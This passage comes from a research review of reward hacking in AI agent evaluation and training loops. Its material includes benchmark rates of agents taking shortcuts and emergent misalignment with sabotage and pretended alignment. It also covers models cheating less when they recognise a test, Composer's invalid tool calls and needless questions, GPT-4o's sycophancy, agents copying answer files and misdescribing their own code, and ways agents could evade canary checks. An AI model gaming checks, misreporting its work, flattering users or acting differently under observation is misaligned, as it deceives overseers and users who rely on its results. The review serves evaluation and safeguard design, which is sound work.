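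The newer model cheated less in every column, and the instruction affected it more. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on computer tasks with the instruction than without it, so a developer cannot assume that such a warning helps.

### Optional shortcuts

An agent may also cheat when an honest solution exists but scores lower. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small machine-learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on a hidden test set.

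In one task, the agent had to predict a value for each row of a table in which many rows came from the same source, such as a user or device. Part of the value depended on measurements in the row, and an agent could learn this part legitimately. The rest was a fixed amount for each source. The visible test contained the same sources as the training data, so an agent could look up their earlier values. The hidden test contained only new sources, so the lookup was useless there.

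Two judge models compared the visible and hidden scores and read each agent's code. The table shows the percentage of runs they classified as reward hacking, with and without a rule in the prompt that warned against such shortcuts.

| Agent | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
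| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the runs that did, it hacked 46.8% of the time. Most of the average fall in hacking under the warning came from GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not reduce hacking. The rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it. Agents rarely hacked out of ignorance, since in six of the seven, at least 88% of the hacking runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the problem.

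The figures without a warning depend partly on what counts as cheating. The basic prompt did not mention that the predictions would have to work for new customers, and a shop that forecasts spending by its existing customers should use their past spending. The warning did mention this kind of overlap, so the 54.0% with the warning is better evidence of hacking. On a third task, where the labels were random and no method could work, the judges found hacking in only 16.3% of runs.

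### Habits that earned high ratings

An agent with a memory can learn the wrong rule from honest feedback. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and their ratings. They ran 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten queries after every tenth round. The agent behaved well for the first 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. By round 60, its safety on the test queries had collapsed. The logs make the cause unusually clear, but a single scenario with few queries does not show that such changes are usually sudden.

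The main experiment used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a memory of past actions and feedback, then a new request for which the rewarded action was wrong. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the rewarded action against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, no model did so in any case.

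Telling the agent that the memories were only reference material and asking it to decide independently helped somewhat, lowering the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote these histories to contain a tempting pattern, so the rates measure how susceptible the models are, not how often real memories would mislead them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested a more natural version, in which agents filled their own memories with successful runs. It covered 11 frontier models in the same four fields and also found a sharp rise in unsafe behaviour.

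Memory can also weaken qualities that the score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder distil strategies from three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs. The model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. An automatic search that improved a coding harness had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-72B, whose refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new harness, which looked harmless, only drew three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

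### Hacking that spreads through training

A habit learned in training on one task can appear on unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to hack tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from the company's real training process. As expected, the model learned to hack. It also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and attempted sabotage, though the tests had rewarded none of these behaviours. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that grows out of narrow training.

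Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were effective: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which presents hacking as acceptable during training. With this prompting, the model still learns to hack, but hacking no longer leads to other kinds of bad behaviour, perhaps because the model no longer associates it with breaking rules.

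Later work shows limits to such remedies. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the benefit of inoculation without a special prompt. It trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then had it practise on coding problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent the emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model may then pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave in a setting that resembles its training, much as Anthropic's model behaved well only in chats.

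MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model knowledge of the hacks, so their 2025 experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an unplanned case. Some computer-use training environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related hacking then appeared in environments outside the training set. The behavior spread only to similar kinds of hacking, much less widely than in the 2025 experiment. The company audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later runs. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, so a model that rarely cheats overall can still learn a specific bad habit.

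Training can also erode safety without hacking or harmful material. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models that had trained on coding tasks they had generated themselves. All of the models gave fewer safe responses afterwards, and the decline was gradual over 200 training steps. A short course of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

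### Whether stronger models game less

Some studies find that stronger models drift less. GPT-4's essays held up better than GPT-3.5's. On SpecBench, the benchmark that exposed the lookup-table compiler, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all models passed the visible tests, but stronger ones had a smaller gap between visible and held-out results, though even the strongest had some gap. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests tool-using agents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks with no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9% of cases.

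Other studies suggest the opposite. Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In the machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 took the shortcuts most often.

Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in how well honest work could score in each test. On SpecBench, an agent can pass the held-out tests by writing a good program, and most failures there came from features that did not work together. A stronger programmer makes fewer of those mistakes, so the gap shrinks without any change in the tendency to cheat. Honest work scores nothing on an impossible task, and it scores less than the shortcut in the tasks that Prasad and colleagues designed. In both cases, skill helps an agent find and use the shortcut. Consistent with this,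 *ImpossibleBench* found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier bugs, perhaps because even cheating requires understanding the code.

Training also affects how readily a model takes shortcuts. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%, the highest rate in the study. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from it.

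Rankings also change from one test to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at combining few hacks with many honest wins. Yet Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 69% of runs on the tasks with optional shortcuts, more than any other agent except Opus 4.6. A developer therefore has to test a model in a particular loop to know how it will behave there.

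The newest models may behave differently in such a test if they recognise it as one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

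Anthropic's audits also suggest that test awareness matters. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company's analysis linked test awareness to a real choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits cover much more than reward hacking, and cheema objects that Anthropic does not report which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much.

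Across an unfinished benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Some of the remaining cases looked at first like grader errors, but Fable had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that evaluators should grade what outside systems record, not the agent's account of its own work. In these cases, that would mean taking the numbers from the code.

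## What loops in deployed products have shown

Companies also run evaluation loops on customers' work, where nobody has planted a shortcut for the agent to find. One documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but companies choose which cases to publish, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often it happens. Without a control, the accounts also rarely show what caused an improvement.

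### A rubric and a separate grader

In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced two loops for the company's agent-hosting service. One, called outcomes, works within a task. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer guide, sets out the steps:

1. The developer writes a description of the work and a rubric with separate, checkable criteria.
2. The agent does the work.
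3. A grader in its own context window checks the result against each criterion and explains which ones failed.
4. The agent revises. The loop ends when the work meets the rubric or after a set number of rounds, three by default and 20 at most.

Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe a run in which an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader opened every cited page and searched it for the quoted words, so its feedback included an outside signal. The first draft met five of seven requirements. It gave no figure for demand charges (fees for a site's peak power use), and it cited a news article for the finances of EVgo, a charging company. The agent then cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The grader rejected this too, because the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The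 third draft passed, and the whole run took 13 minutes.

Some of this improvement came from requirements the agent did not have at the start. Its instructions were only to cover demand charges, but the rubric required a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. Kamoi and colleagues' objection to unfair first prompts applies here, since the agent might have included the figure if the first prompt had asked for it. Nowicki and Bhat agree that giving the agent the rubric helps, but they expect an agent that grades itself to skip checks such as reopening a page it has already cited.

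The grader also approved a brief that broke the rubric. The rubric required EVgo's most recent annual or quarterly report, but the brief, from a May 2026 run, gave the company's loss for 2024. US-listed companies report every quarter, so newer figures should have been available. The grader runs on the same model as the agent, so the two can make the same mistakes even though the grader has a fresh context.

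Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything by default. For example, if a rubric only requires a brief to cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief without opening a source. They advise requiring evidence for each criterion, because a lenient grader ends the loop while the brief is still faulty, which is worse than the extra round an overly strict grader causes.

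In Anthropic's tests, agents that used outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in "a standard prompting loop", with the largest gains on hard problems. Success rose by 8.4% on Word files and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. The company does not disclose the number of tasks, the starting rates, the cost of the extra rounds or who judged success. It also doesn't say whether the standard loop had the rubric in its prompt, so the gain could come from the separate grader or from clearer instructions.

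### A scheduled review of past sessions

The other loop, dreaming, works across tasks. Agents add notes to a memory store as they work, and over many sessions the store accumulates duplicates and outdated entries. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads the store together with the records of up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding patterns it finds across the sessions. This takes minutes to a few hours. The feature is still a research preview.

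The process never changes the original store, so a developer can compare the two stores and discard the new one. This helps protect against the failure that ACE's developers saw, when one rewrite erased almost the whole memory. But the process does not test the new memory on any tasks. It also has no separate input for scores, so it can learn from an evaluation only if the verdict is in the session records, for example as a grader's explanation or a user's complaint.

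Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, reported that completion rates rose roughly sixfold in its tests with dreaming. Because a rate cannot exceed 100%, its agents must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. Anthropic mentions that the agents remembered workarounds for certain file types and tools. If most tasks were failing on such details, a few lines of advice could have fixed many of the failures, and an agent that already handles its files well would gain much less.

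Neither company defines completion, so it may not mean that a lawyer would accept the draft. It is also unclear whether Harvey's comparison agents had ordinary memory or none. Memory alone may have a substantial effect. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer credits memory with making document verification 30% faster.

### Training on users' responses

Cursor changes the weights of its coding model, Composer, on the basis of what users do with its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

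1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning updates all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs on a set of benchmarks, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything they measure.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

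The loop runs quickly so that the model learns almost entirely from its own current behaviour. This avoids the problem that made fine-tuning fail in the SCoRe experiments, where models practised on mistakes they no longer made. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would make it easier to strengthen a behaviour past the point where it helps.

One of the benchmarks in step 4 is CursorBench, whose tasks come from real coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median task has 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Robinson's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) reports that Cursor keeps the codebase that supplies most of CursorBench's tasks out of training, and that agents had searched the project's version history and the web for finished solutions on public benchmarks.

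Cursor also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Jackson and colleagues report these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Cursor's figures are smaller than Anthropic's but are better evidence, because they come from an A/B test, which has a proper control. However, Cursor does not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error. The measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they are not an independent test of whether the code is better.

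The share of edits that users keep can rise even as the agent becomes less useful. Suppose the agent makes one edit per request, and users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy requests and 40% of those on 20 risky ones, or 80 edits out of 100. If the agent stops attempting the risky requests, users keep 72 edits out of 80. The share rises from 80% to 90%, but users lose eight edits they would have kept.

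Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests the next change as a programmer types, learned from which suggestions users accepted or rejected, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In September 2025, Cursor reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Users still benefit because they have fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss, but the model was not supplying noticeably more useful code.

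### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Both exploited the step that turns users' responses into rewards.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the example was neither rewarded nor penalized. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

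In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor could not simply penalise all questions, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. The team noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward until the share of responses with edits was stable. It has not published the new formula.

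Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to sustain. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who need working software will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They note that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. When a broken tool call removed an example from training, the user's annoyance had no effect. Cursor discovered the needless questions through its own monitoring.

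Monitoring also exposed hacks in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two that monitoring agents found in training tasks where the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. For finding hacks, close inspection therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the users are real.

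### When users reward the wrong behaviour

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a stronger test of Cursor's claim. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

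Benchmarks of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the benchmark and A/B test results were favourable.

The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Public use revealed the problem quickly, so Cursor's claim is partly right. But the ratings and the A/B test, the two signals an automatic loop would have used, had both favoured the worse model.

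OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no test of the update without the ratings reward. OpenAI also changed its release process so that concerns about behaviour can now block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

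Programmers may be harder to please with flattery than people who want personal advice, because failing code is hard to ignore. An edit that stays in the code is also better evidence of quality than an immediate rating, since the user has had time to run it. Cursor's other measure, dissatisfied follow-ups, is more like a thumbs-down, and a coding agent could reduce them by sounding confident about bad work.

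Ratings can favour potentially harmful answers even without a faulty update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The study measured the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred, but training on those ratings could make such conversations more common.

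Users are also slow to stop a model's habit that does them little harm. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

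The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, perhaps because later training reused some of the model's own outputs. No benchmark score fell. OpenAI first measured the increase in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, but it found the cause only after the release of GPT-5.4 the following March. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too.

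### An optimiser that deleted the rubric

The most detailed account of failures in deployed loops is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, by Vansh Wahi, part of which came up in the previous section. Over several months in 2026, Wahi ran loops in which one model rewrote another's prompt to raise its score. Nine of the ten sets of test cases came from legal and commercial documents, and the tenth was about code quality. The paper sorts the failures into four classes:

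| Source of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The judge model | It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under load; an expert gave it 1 |
| The scoring code | It silently turned unreadable ratings into a default score of 3 |
| The reference answers | A bug marked some contract clauses as acceptable although reviewers had described violations |
| Reward hacking | Agents copied the expected answers from saved result files |

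An optimiser was rewriting a judge model's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, so the scoring code recorded the default score of 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop kept this prompt as its best version until a person noticed.

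A constant score can have a lower average error than a real judge because it is never far from the middle. If experts rate three programs 1, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.67 points on average. A score of 3 for every program is off by only 1 point on average, but it doesn't show which program is best.

The bug in the reference answers did more lasting damage. An agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, but the faulty reference answer made this count as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. If a person had only been reading the scores, with no optimiser acting on them, the same bug would have produced one wrong mark.

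Agents with access to saved results scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without those files or any tools, they scored 68.1%. On five other sets, the score fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. These differences may overstate how much the agents cheated, because removing the tools can also make honest work harder. In one run without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still instructed the agent to read a reference file.

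The optimiser that filled explanations with terms the judge favoured raised their pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The judge whose agreement with the reference scores fell from 80% in tuning to 51.9% overall did even worse on new code. The 51.9% covers all 54 code directories, including the 15 used for tuning, so agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. However, humans scored only the 15 tuning directories and another model scored the rest, so that model's errors may account for part of the drop.

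Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric never raised agreement on the 54 directories above the initial 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that removing a choice works better than giving advice. The idea is sensible, but the improvement over the starting prompt is 28 directories instead of 25, from one run of each version, which could easily be chance.

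### Safeguards that outrank the judge

Wahi's response to these failures is PROCTOR, a system that separates the powers to propose, judge and apply a change:

1. An orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the agent on the test cases.
2. A critic reads the failed cases and explains the cause, but may not suggest new wording.
3. An optimiser drafts a small change to the prompt, but cannot apply it.
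4. Mechanical checks reject the draft if it contains too many edits or examples, includes an instruction to open files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
5. A judge model called the Teacher reviews the wording, for example to see whether a new rule would hold for other cases or only fits the ones in the test.
6. The orchestrator applies the change and runs the cases again. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

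A draft that fails a mechanical check cannot go ahead, even if the Teacher approves it. This order also uses the fewest tokens. In a run with 100 cases, the critic, optimiser and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million.

PROCTOR also hides some cases from the models that propose and review changes, and shows them only the overall pass rate on those cases. Its other safeguard is the canary case, a test that an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi got the idea when a reference answer mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation, and the agents that passed had plainly copied the answer. A perfect score on a set with a canary therefore triggers an investigation.

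In about 50 rounds with these safeguards, 13 changes were rejected or reversed. Six lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, although the Teacher had approved them. Three were drafts with instructions to use tools. Two had more examples than the mechanical check allowed, but only because the optimiser's instructions permitted more. The last two were the placeholder rubric and the canary case. Wahi counts all 13 as bad changes that PROCTOR stopped, which is too generous because the paper reports that the loop adopted the placeholder rubric and a person caught it.

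The evidence from hidden cases is thin as well. In the 100-case run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi regards this as a defensible sign that the improvement carries over to new cases. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test often changed the result by one case. Sets with fewer than 20 cases had no hidden cases. The paper also does not compare PROCTOR with an ordinary optimiser, so it cannot show how much PROCTOR reduces failures or whether it slows improvement.

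Wahi acknowledges other gaps. The mechanical checks catch only problems that someone listed in advance, and they cannot detect when a judge has ranked a typing error above a serious breach of contract. The Teacher has the same weaknesses as any judge model. After a rejection, the optimiser gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of fixing the prompt. An agent could also escape the canary by failing it on purpose. Wahi has not seen this happen, but it is a realistic concern with models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test.
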